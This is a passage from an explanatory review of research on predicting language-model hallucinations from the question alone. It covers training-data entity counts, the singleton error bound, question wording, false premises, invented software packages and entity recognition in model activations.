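Counting the searches worked better for Search-R1. The more often it searched, the worse its answers tended to be. The correlation was −0.28 to −0.32, depending on the retriever, which is stronger than for any predictor in the study. For R1-Searcher, the correlation was −0.11 to −0.19. However, the count is complete only when the model stops searching, while a score for the first search is available early enough to change what the model does next.

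## How often the training data mention the subject

When a model answers from memory, its answer depends on the information in its training data about the subject of the question. Researchers call the people, places and things in that data entities. Entity popularity is the number of times an entity appears in the training data, or a substitute for that number, such as the page views of its Wikipedia article. Measuring it requires no access to the model. Unlike average IDF, it measures only the subject.

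### Making the count

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, a book published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. Searching the training text for "choke" would greatly overestimate how much it contains about Woods's book, because the results would include Palahniuk's novel and every mention of choking.

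Entity-linking software avoids this problem by using the surrounding text to decide which entity each mention refers to, then attaching that entity's identifier from a database. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, linked the entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. Comparing two entities' lists gives the number of documents that mention both.

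Counting names as strings is less accurate but easier on very large collections. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) searched Dolma, the 11-terabyte open training text of the OLMo models, for every known name of each entity and added up the matches. Counting 100 entities took 20 minutes with a compressed index, compared with 20 hours using plain text search. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an index called Infini-gram, which counts a phrase in four trillion tokens within milliseconds. A local copy needs about 28 terabytes of disk space and takes 100 hours to build on 128 processors, but requires no graphics chips.

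String counts are least reliable for obscure entities, because they more often share a name. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. A count can also be too low if it misses an alias, such as "NYC" for New York City.

China appears 441 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, and even Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*). But about two-thirds of the English-named entities in a large database appear fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, and only about 5% appear more than 100,000 times, according to He and colleagues. Because the counts vary so widely, researchers usually work with their logarithms.

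When the training text is secret, the most common proxy for how often it mentions a subject is Wikipedia page views. Others include the number of links to the subject's Wikipedia article and the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a database of facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, combines six such measures. These measures don't always match. Braslavski and colleagues found that page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters.

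Counts from an open collection may be a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five collections, and the rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. But most of the questions are about well-documented subjects, so the agreement could be weaker for obscure ones.

### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They checked this rule by reading one relevant document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% something useful.

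Even with this noisy count, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The relationship also depends on the model. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. Estimating a model's error risk from a count therefore requires first fitting the count to graded answers from that model.

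Questions about rare facts might be harder for reasons other than their rarity in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving human annotators the relevant text, and the annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The deletions substantially reduced accuracy on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed it little on those with few, which both versions answered badly. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection and shortened the training accordingly, but the experiment is still good evidence that the documents themselves matter.

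In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Chan and colleagues cite PopQA and the work of Kandpal and colleagues as showing that an entity's popularity sharply predicts whether a model answers correctly. The page views of a question's subject are available before the model answers, so PopQA comes closer to testing query-only prediction than the relevant-document count does.

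PopQA remains difficult for small models. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, measured accuracies of 13% for Qwen3-4B, 16% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Llama 3 8B, all before post-training. The correct answer was somewhere among each model's most probable completions about twice as often. They argue that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. Take two facts with the same relation p, such as "was written by", where the subjects are s1 and s2 and the answers o1 and o2. If the facts occur n1 and n2 times, training roughly maximizes

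n1 × P(o1 | s1, p) + n2 × P(o2 | s2, p)

When n1 is hundreds of times larger than n2, the model loses little by ignoring the subject and giving o1 both times. GPT-4's answer about *Choke* fits this pattern.

Errors about popular and obscure subjects also differ in how highly the model ranks the correct answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, and measured the correct answer's rank among all possible next tokens. The median rank on TriviaQA was 5 or 6, so these errors were often near misses. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, it was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B.

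### Fact counts in an open model

Researchers can count facts in the same text that the OLMo models learned from. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on copies of OLMo-7B saved at different points in training. Its measure of frequency, like that of Kandpal and colleagues, was the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer. In the last copy, the logarithm of this number correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation had already reached 0.95 less than a tenth of the way through training.

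That figure overstates how well counts predict correct answers. Calculating the probability of a correct answer requires grouping facts, and averaging over a group hides the differences between individual facts. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict single facts with a simple rule that the model would answer correctly if a fact's count reached a threshold. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and the rule was right 82% of the time. But OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been right almost as often. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same facts they scored it on, which inflates the rule's measured accuracy.

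The rule was right only 63% of the time in Catalan. OLMo correctly recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the threshold, probably because it had learned many of them from English text. Counting mentions only in the language of the question can therefore badly underestimate what a model can recall.

### Counting without the answer

Given the question of where Dante was born, a query-only predictor can't count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, because it doesn't have the answer. It can count only the documents that mention Dante. This is a serious limitation because a famous subject can have obscure attributes. For example, a question about Einstein's birthday and a question about the name of his first landlord get the same count.

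Kandpal and colleagues found that a simpler count, the number of documents that mention the question's entity, correlated with accuracy over all questions. But the correlation disappeared among questions whose entity and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Models are most likely to fail on these questions, so the count doesn't predict accuracy where a warning would be most useful.

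One could instead count documents that mention Einstein near "landlord", a word from the question. But different texts express the same relation in different words. Min and colleagues give the example of "employed by" and "worked at", and leave relations out of their counts for this reason. Sun and colleagues tried a broader measure, the popularity of the attribute that the question asks about. GPT-4 was right on 43% of questions about common attributes and 37% about rare ones, but ChatGPT did better on rare attributes (22%) than on common ones (19%), so the attribute's popularity is evidently not a dependable correction.

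The order of the names in a question also matters. In an example from He and colleagues, OLMo-2 13B confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. They tested the effect by asking OLMo-2 32B to confirm 1,005 marriages between a person with at least 100,000 mentions in Dolma and one with at most 1,000. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the famous spouse's name came first and 45% when it came second. When both spouses were famous, the order made no significant difference.

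The two versions of each question contain the same names, so a predictor that adds or averages the names' counts would give both versions the same score, even though their error rates differ by 26 percentage points. To distinguish them, the predictor would also have to use the order of the names. All of the marriages were real, so part of the difference may come from a greater tendency to say yes when a famous name comes first.

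Some questions contain the possible answers. For "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", a query-only predictor can count how often each country appears in the training data. OLMo-2's training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil's area is about 15 times as large. Chan and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 32B's answers to 18 kinds of comparison question during training. In the earliest saved copy, the ratio of the two counts was the most important factor in the model's choice for 15 of the 18 kinds. With more training, the order of the names and then the true values usually became more important.

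In small models that Chan and colleagues trained, a weaker preference for the more frequent entity persisted until late in training. On questions involving two entities, popularity can therefore cause errors instead of preventing them. The ratio of the entities' counts in the training data shows which answer the preference favors, but not whether that answer is wrong.

### Why the singleton bound is an average

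The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for arbitrary facts also depends on counts. In their setting, the training text consists of N statements, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

Suppose the text has ten birthday statements: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two other people have one each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people are singletons. The rate is calculated over statements because Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. About one in five future questions should therefore concern a birthday that the model has never seen. The model can only guess those, and a guess will be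 right about one time in 365.

The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each give to the answers whose probability under the model is above 1/E. If there are 100 million birthday statements, sr is 0.20 and δ is zero, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the model must get at least 18% of the questions wrong. With one million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%.

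The proof assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, so the model can't use a pattern to guess them, as it could guess a person's nationality from their name. It also assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as those in the training text, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that every statement is true. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last two assumptions fail.

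Calibration is the most important condition for chat systems. Pretraining tends to keep the miscalibration term δ small, but later training can increase it, making the bound weak or vacuous. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model is badly calibrated.

The bound applies to the average over all questions, so it can't be used to identify which ones a model will get wrong. These need not be the singletons, because a model could remember every singleton and still reach the bound through its guesses about birthdays it had never seen. Real models remember rare facts less reliably than that. BLOOM-176B failed on about three-quarters of TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents in its training data.

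With an average error rate of 18%, errors could be almost perfectly predictable from the query or not predictable at all. If 18% of the questions had an error risk near 1 and the rest had a risk near 0, the best possible query-only predictor would have an AUROC near 1.0. If every question had a risk of 18%, no query-only predictor could have an AUROC above 0.5 on average.

### Rare subjects can produce fewer fabrications

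Most of the evidence so far concerns accuracy, which counts "I don't know" as a failure. Sun and colleagues recorded abstentions separately. They took entities from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, ranked each type by popularity and divided it into head, torso and tail groups, from most to least popular. Each group accounts for a third of the type's total popularity, which is so uneven that more than 99.9% of films are in the tail. They then generated 18,171 questions about randomly chosen entities, with about the same number for each group, and told each model to answer "unsure" if it wasn't confident.

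Their "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, unlike the rate that Artificial Analysis uses. The attempt rates below, and the error rates among attempts, are calculated from their published results.

| Model | Entity group | Questions attempted | Wrong among attempts | Wrong among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | head | 63.6% | 37% | 23.3% |
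| GPT-4 | torso | 53.1% | 37% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4 | tail | 34.9% | 46% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | head | 46.5% | 65% | 30.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | torso | 46.2% | 71% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | tail | 44.7% | 86% | 38.6% |

When they attempted an answer, both models were more likely to be wrong about rare entities than about common ones. Llama 2 attempted almost as many questions about rare entities as about common ones, so it gave more false answers about the rare ones. GPT-4 attempted far fewer questions about rare entities, so it gave fewer false answers about them despite its higher error rate.

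Suppose a predictor gives tail questions the highest risk and head questions the lowest. The published figures are enough to calculate its AUROC because the three groups are about the same size. For predicting answers that are not correct, the AUROC is 0.61 for both models. For predicting false answers, it is 0.54 for Llama 2 and 0.45 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is worse than chance because its false answers tended to be on questions about more popular subjects. Exact popularity figures might predict better than three groups.

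Language models can also give false answers about well-known entities. On the most popular tenth of the head entities, GPT-4 answered 46% of the questions correctly and 21% falsely. Some false answers about popular entities may have causes inside the model that can't be measured by counting mentions in the training data.

A subject's popularity still affects the accuracy of newer models, though the effect depends on the model and the task. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each text into single claims and had another small model check the claims against Wikipedia. For GPT-5, 74% to 88% of claims about popular subjects were supported, depending on the category, compared with 50% to 63% of claims about obscure ones. The small models were less accurate, and their figures for obscure subjects were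 often only about half those for popular ones.

Part of this gap may come from the checking, because obscure entities have short Wikipedia articles that leave many true claims unsupported. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results as evidence, the gap between popular and obscure entities shrank by almost half for GPT-5. But it shrank mostly because fewer claims about popular entities passed, so the extra text may have made the checker less accurate. Comparing stated river lengths avoids both problems. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, even though the popular rivers are generally longer.

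*Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of the available facts that it states. It measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. From the least to the most popular of three groups, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% to 39% while its precision rose only from 76% to 79%, so its accounts of obscure entities were less complete but only slightly less accurate. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose more, from 51% to 63%, while Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51% to 54%.

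The effect of popularity can disappear on questions that need reasoning as well as facts. *CommonWhy* (2026), a set of causal questions about real entities, found that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 68.5% of questions about popular entities and 67.9% of those about obscure ones. All these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, whose very different readiness to guess would probably change the relation between popularity and fabrication again.

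### Counts as a trigger for retrieval

A system that can search for information can respond to a low count by searching, instead of answering from memory or refusing. Min and colleagues built such a system, QuCo-RAG, and tested it mainly on questions that require several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?"

Before the model answers, QuCo-RAG extracts the entities from the question and looks up their counts in the OLMo-2 training text. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves passages and puts them in the prompt. This check predicts fabrication using only the query. As the model writes, a second check tests whether the pair of entities in each claim ever occur close together in the training text. If they don't, the system retrieves more passages and the model rewrites the sentence.

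In the example, the film's low count triggered a search, which gave the model the correct director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then made up a name for his mother, Anna Żuławski. The second check found that the mother's and son's names never occurred together, and another search produced the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

Min and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, removing each check in turn. Accuracy here is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

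| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20.1% | 0 |
| One search for every question | 23.7% | 1.00 |
| Check on the question only | 27.6% | 0.76 |
| Check on the answer only | 30.2% | 1.82 |
| Both checks | 32.7% | 2.61 |

Checking each question to decide whether to search was 3.9 percentage points more accurate than searching for every question, and it used about a quarter fewer searches. Min and colleagues conclude that selective retrieval can be better than constant retrieval. That may be right, but the gain is suspiciously large. If the two methods treated the 76% of questions with a search identically, the whole gain had to come from the other 24%, where retrieval would have had to lower accuracy by about 16 points. Other differences between the two methods probably contributed.

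Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10 million also barely changed the full system's accuracy or its number of searches, so the experiment doesn't show where the line between safe and risky should be. Averaging can also mislead, because a question about Einstein and a colleague with five mentions has a very high average even though the model may know nothing about the colleague.

Mention counts had a clear advantage for the rarest entities. On questions whose entities had at most ten mentions, QuCo-RAG was 10 to 17 points more accurate than the model without retrieval. Two competing methods, which trigger searches based on the model's token probabilities and related signals, also searched on these questions but gained almost nothing. Between 11 and 1,000 mentions, they came closer to QuCo-RAG's accuracy. Above 1,000 mentions, the competing methods' accuracy fell, so even for this small model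 the risk didn't decline steadily with popularity.

Min and colleagues also used the OLMo-2 counts for models whose training data are secret. On the same dataset, GPT-5-chat's accuracy was 50.1% without retrieval, 51.0% with one search for every question and 59.7% with QuCo-RAG. The QuCo-RAG result reflects both checks together, and their effects were measured separately only for OLMo-2 7B, so it is unclear how much the counts for the question's entities helped GPT-5-chat.

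A count of zero is harder to interpret than a low one. The entity may be obscure, newer than the collection, or nonexistent, or the user may have misspelled its name. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and found that the models behave much as they do with rare real ones. Searching is reasonable in every case, although a search for an invented concept should find nothing.

### Errors on facts the model knows

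Counts are meant to detect missing knowledge, but a model can also fail to produce a fact that it has learned. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, wrote several versions of each question and tested them on Llama 2 7B-chat. They kept the facts that the model got right on some versions and wrong on others. They counted uncertain and irrelevant replies as wrong, along with false ones.

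They estimated popularity from a year of Wikipedia page views and found that less popular subjects had only slightly more of these errors. The kinds of error didn't vary with popularity. In samples of about 50 errors from each of four popularity bands, ranging from fewer than 10,000 views to more than a million, 26 to 28 errors in each band were wrong entities. Counting how often the training data mention the subject can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones here, because both versions of the question have the same subject and differ only in wording.

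## How the question is worded

Rephrasing alone could make Llama 2 7B-chat get a question wrong, so part of the error risk must come from the wording. The usual advice is to be specific, which can mean three different things. A question can identify its referent, meaning the person, thing or time it is about. "When did the Giants last reach the playoffs?" doesn't, because the Giants could be a football team or a baseball team. A question can also have a narrow topic, such as a point of case law, or contain rare words.

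Queries often have some of these properties without the others. "What does heteroscedasticity mean?" has a narrow topic and a rare word, but its referent is clear and any statistics textbook has the answer. The question about Adam Kalai's birthday also has a clear referent, and its topic is ordinary, as are its words apart from the name, yet DeepSeek-V3 fabricated answers to it.

### A survey of question features

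Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, measured these properties separately in 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered them from a supplied passage, by multiple choice, or open-ended with no help.

To estimate a question's risk of hallucination, the researchers had a model paraphrase it, kept six versions close to the original in meaning, and had GPT-4o answer each version once. They scored each answer by combining a judge model's verdict (weight 0.6) with two measures of word overlap (0.3 and 0.1), and used 0.5 as the cutoff for labeling it a hallucination. The judge's verdict alone determined the label, because the overlap measures could contribute at most 0.4. A question was "safe" if none of the six answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were. About 31% of the questions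 were risky.

GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 yes-or-no features, and standard software measured its length and grammatical structure. Watson and colleagues then fitted an ordinal regression, which predicts a category on an ordered scale:

log(P(worse than k) / P(k or better)) = β1x1 + β2x2 + … − τk

Here k is "safe" or "borderline", each x is a feature (1 if present, 0 if absent), and τk is a cut-off between categories. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A feature with coefficient β multiplies the odds of a worse category by e^β, its odds ratio.

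Suppose a question has a 30% chance of being risky, or odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. With an odds ratio of 2.38 for lack of specificity, an otherwise identical question that lacked specificity would have odds of 0.43 × 2.38 = 1.02, or a chance of about 51%. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and one below 1 means lower risk.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Rank correlation with risk | Adjusted change in chance of "risky" |
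|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 0.27 | +20 to +21 points |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 0.16 | +8 to +10 points |
| Pronouns without a clear referent | 1.24 | 0.11 | +6 to +7 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 0.06 | +1 to +2 points |
| Presupposition | 1.06 | 0.05 | +1 to +2 points |
| Domain specificity | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0 to +1 point |
| Answerability | 0.33 | −0.23 | no reliable estimate |

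"Lack of specificity" mostly means an unclear referent, though the label also covers vague tasks such as "Tell me about Tesla". It has by far the largest effect of the three properties. Rare words, which average IDF also measures, hardly matter. A narrow topic also hardly matters on average, although that average could hide opposite effects in different fields.

Even a question's lack of specificity predicts its risk poorly. A rank correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the risk ranking. With so many questions, a weak effect can be statistically significant and still be a poor basis for deciding which questions to block.

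### Format, length and labels

The odds ratios come from a fit that leaves out the dataset and the format, but the share of risky questions varied by format. It was 8% for questions with a passage, 23% for multiple-choice questions and 44.5% for open-ended ones. A feature that is common in open-ended questions could therefore appear to raise the risk even if it has no effect.

The last column of the table adjusts for this by comparing questions that are similar in dataset, format and other features. The effects of specificity and clause complexity remain, and leaving out any one dataset barely changes the main coefficients. The adjustment doesn't work for answerability, because GPT-4o labelled 93% of the questions answerable and the rest had too few close matches.

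The pooled fit can be misleading about question length. Among open-ended questions, the risk rose sharply with length, but the pooled odds ratio is 0.81, which makes longer questions appear safer. Watson and colleagues suggest that longer questions provide helpful context. A simpler explanation for the pooled result is that their measure of length includes any supplied passage, so many of the longest inputs were in the format with the fewest errors.

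The same version of GPT-4o labelled the features and answered the questions, which is harder to correct for. Watson and colleagues treat labelling mistakes as random noise, which would make the effects look smaller than they are. But the mistakes may depend on which facts GPT-4o has learned. For example, it labelled "Beyoncé would take a break from music in which year?" unanswerable, although she announced a break in 2010. A model that hasn't learned a fact may label the question unanswerable and also answer it wrongly. The label would then still help to predict errors, but it would partly measure what the model has learned, and rewording the question wouldn't prevent those errors.

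An unclear question can also make a reasonable answer look wrong. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a question in Natural Questions that doesn't specify the championship or the year. The reference answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, counted as an error, although Leicester has played in the English league called the Championship. Another question asks who wrote the "Wedding March" also known as "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, who did write "Here Comes the Bride", but the reference answer is Mendelssohn.

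Huang and colleagues used a small model to identify underspecified questions, and it flagged 16% of TriviaQA and 53% of FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right only 71% to 77% of the time on labelled examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the underspecified questions in all four datasets tested.

Rewriting these questions to make them specific raised GPT-4o's word-overlap score on Natural Questions from 37% to 57%. Scores rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, all but Gemini on TriviaQA. However, the model that rewrote the questions had access to the reference answers and could choose the interpretation that matched them, so part of the improvement comes from fixing mismatches between the questions and the answer key.

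### Removing the referent

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a missing referent by removing the main referent from each of 142 factual questions while keeping the answer key. For example, a question asking which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions. Comparing each question with its own reduced version rules out the explanation that vague questions tend to be about harder facts.

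| Outcome | Full question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request, refusal or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the prompt left out the referent, the models' attempted answers were wrong more often, as the survey would suggest, with P(wrong | attempt) rising from 0.39 to 0.52. But the models asked for the missing information about a third of the time, so P(attempt) fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The share of prompts that ended in a wrong answer, which is the product of these two probabilities, therefore fell from about 0.38 to 0.345.

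On these prompts, a predictor that flags every prompt with a missing referent would have an AUROC of 0.64 for answers that are not correct but only 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for wrong answers.

The size of the effect also depended on the model. For Gemma 3 27B, the error rate among attempts rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, but for Nemotron 3 Super it rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. The models named the referent they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to the reduced questions.

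Two people graded the responses and agreed closely, but both counted most clarification requests as wrong answers, which nearly hid the main result. Sadi and colleagues noticed the mistake before the final analysis and relabelled 238 replies to reduced questions as abstentions. If all of these had counted as wrong, the share of reduced questions with wrong answers would have been about 68% instead of 34.5%.

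The same problem may affect the survey of GPT-4o, whose judge could mark a response only as correct or incorrect. If GPT-4o had asked which Tesla the user meant, the survey would probably have counted that as a hallucination. The odds ratio of 2.38 may therefore partly reflect appropriate requests for clarification.

The two studies also appear to disagree about narrow topics. In the experiment, the models were wrong on 57% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34% of the general ones, and the gap was at least 21 points for every model. But more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. The gap may therefore be due more to trick questions than to narrow topics.

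### Training a classifier on the text

A classifier can also learn from the wording directly, without a list of features. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, built one called HalluciBot, using the same collection of questions and an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They trained it as follows:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites a question in five very different ways that keep its meaning.
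2. It answers the original and each rewrite once, with random sampling, and software compares the six answers with the reference.
3. If at least one answer is wrong, the question gets the label "hallucinatory".
4. RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, learns to predict this label from the original question and a tag for its format.

The first three steps, which produced more than 2.2 million answers, are needed only for training. After that, HalluciBot works as an assessor. RoBERTa scores each new question by itself, which takes much less compute than running a large model.

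On 22,854 test questions, HalluciBot had an accuracy of 69.5% and an F1 score of 76.0%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged questions that are hallucinatory, with recall, the share of hallucinatory questions that are flagged. But 59.3% of the test questions were labeled hallucinatory, so flagging every question would give an accuracy of 59.3% and an F1 score of 74.4%. HalluciBot improves on that baseline by about ten points in accuracy and less than two in F1.

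About 94% of the test questions were multiple choice and none came with a passage, whereas most of the training questions were open-ended. The result therefore provides little evidence about the open-ended questions on which models make most of their errors. Even on familiar formats, assessors built on embeddings of the question tend to lose accuracy on new topics.

The label also sets a low bar, since one wrong answer in six is enough to make a question "hallucinatory." If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the question has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) of getting that label. About a fifth of the "hallucinatory" test questions had only one wrong answer. HalluciBot had particular trouble with questions that had one or two wrong answers. This is unsurprising, because many of them could easily have received the other label with a different six samples.

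HalluciBot can also choose among rewrites of a question. With its guidance, reported accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 95.7%, counting a question as correct if any of five attempts gave the right answer. Rewriting the flagged questions without that guidance reached 92.9% by the same standard, so the guidance added at most three points.

### False premises

"Who is the king of France now?" is simple and unambiguous, but it assumes France has a king. A model that supplies a name has fabricated an answer. GPT-4o found presuppositions in 87% of the survey questions, and their odds ratio was only 1.06. Nearly every question assumes something, so a predictor has to determine whether the assumption is false, which usually requires knowledge of the subject.

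The risk from a false premise varies widely between models. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) gave 110 questions with false premises to the on-device language model that Apple offers developers and to three other models of similar size. Apple's model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of them, compared with 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B. An answer counted only if the model reported a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Apple's model nearly always reported about 99, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how the models report confidence. Even so, a false premise alone is not enough to estimate the risk for a particular model.

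False premises cause hallucinations in other languages too. In the Arabic questions of *HalluScore*, they did so in every model tested, as did deliberately confusing wording. Plain knowledge questions caused the fewest hallucinations.

Most questions have no false premise, so detecting false premises before answering would help with only a minority of questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found false presuppositions in about 13 of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In their tests on simple facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions but accepted only 76.3% of true ones.

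Suppose 100 questions each have one presupposition, and 13 of those presuppositions are false. At those rates, Gemini would catch 12 of the false ones but also reject about 21 true ones. If the questions were about cancer, where it accepted only 31% of the true presuppositions, it would reject about 60 true ones. A detector can therefore score very well on a test made up entirely of false premises and still reject many true ones in ordinary use.

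Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly works best at realistic rates of false premises, but their score for ordinary questions measures only whether the model wrongly tries to correct the user. A model that accepts a true premise and then fabricates the answer still gets a perfect score, so the comparison shows the harm from wrong corrections but doesn't measure the overall rate of fabrication.

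### Invented names

A question about something that doesn't exist is one kind of false-premise question. *PhantomBench* has 62,411 invented names, such as "levamisole dermatitis", made by recombining parts of real ones. None of them has a match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models gave information about these names as if they were real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when asked what the name meant. The second wording takes existence for granted, and it doubled the rate. The rate varied even more between models, from 7.3% overall for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

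Programming requests that lead models to fabricate can look ordinary. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that mostly involved nonexistent software or impossible tasks. The models fabricated a solution in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. A request to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist, fooled 16 of the 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip.

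The models fabricated in response to 94% of requests for invented JavaScript packages, but only 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name. A predictor that looks for odd spelling would therefore flag requests that models handle fairly well and miss the ones that almost always lead to fabrication.

Fabrication rates also varied with how a request presented the task. Requests for an example "for our internal docs" led to fabrication 64% of the time, compared with 43% to 44% for requests that began as a quick question or came from someone learning the language. The 95% interval for the 21-point gap runs from 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared with only one framing, so the comparison is between different tasks.

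Dasu and colleagues also found that the request accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model for 15%. The rest came from chance and from particular combinations of request and model. On this test, a predictor that used only the request could therefore explain at most about a third of the variation.

Some control requests differed from the impossible ones only in naming a real package instead of an invented one. The models handled 95% of the controls correctly and wrongly refused only one of 1,547. Real and invented names look equally plausible, but a program can check a package name against the official registry before the model writes any code. The check fails if an attacker has already registered a name that models often invent, and the user may then install malicious software.

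## Whether the model recognises the entity

A program can look up a package name in a registry, but no registry covers every person, film or disease that a user might ask about. The model's activations may offer a substitute. A name that occurred often in training produces different activations from an unfamiliar or invented one, and a probe can detect this difference before the model writes its answer.

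### How a model recalls a fact

When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu", the information passes through several stages. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, summarize them from work that Mor Geva and colleagues published in 2023:

1. In the early layers, the model builds up the vectors at the name until they encode many facts about Obama.
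2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, "of". Attention is the mechanism by which the vector at one token takes in information from other tokens.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the requested attribute, which determines the next token.

If the model learned little about a person, the early layers have few facts to add and the upper layers have little to extract. The model still has to produce a next word, so it might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

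Shared names cause less trouble for activations than for string counts, because activations also depend on the surrounding text. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tested whether the activations of five models grouped mentions of the same entity together and separated them from mentions of other entities. Scores analogous to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9. Information about identity was already present in the early layers, in a small part of the space of possible vectors.

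### Estimating knowledge from a name

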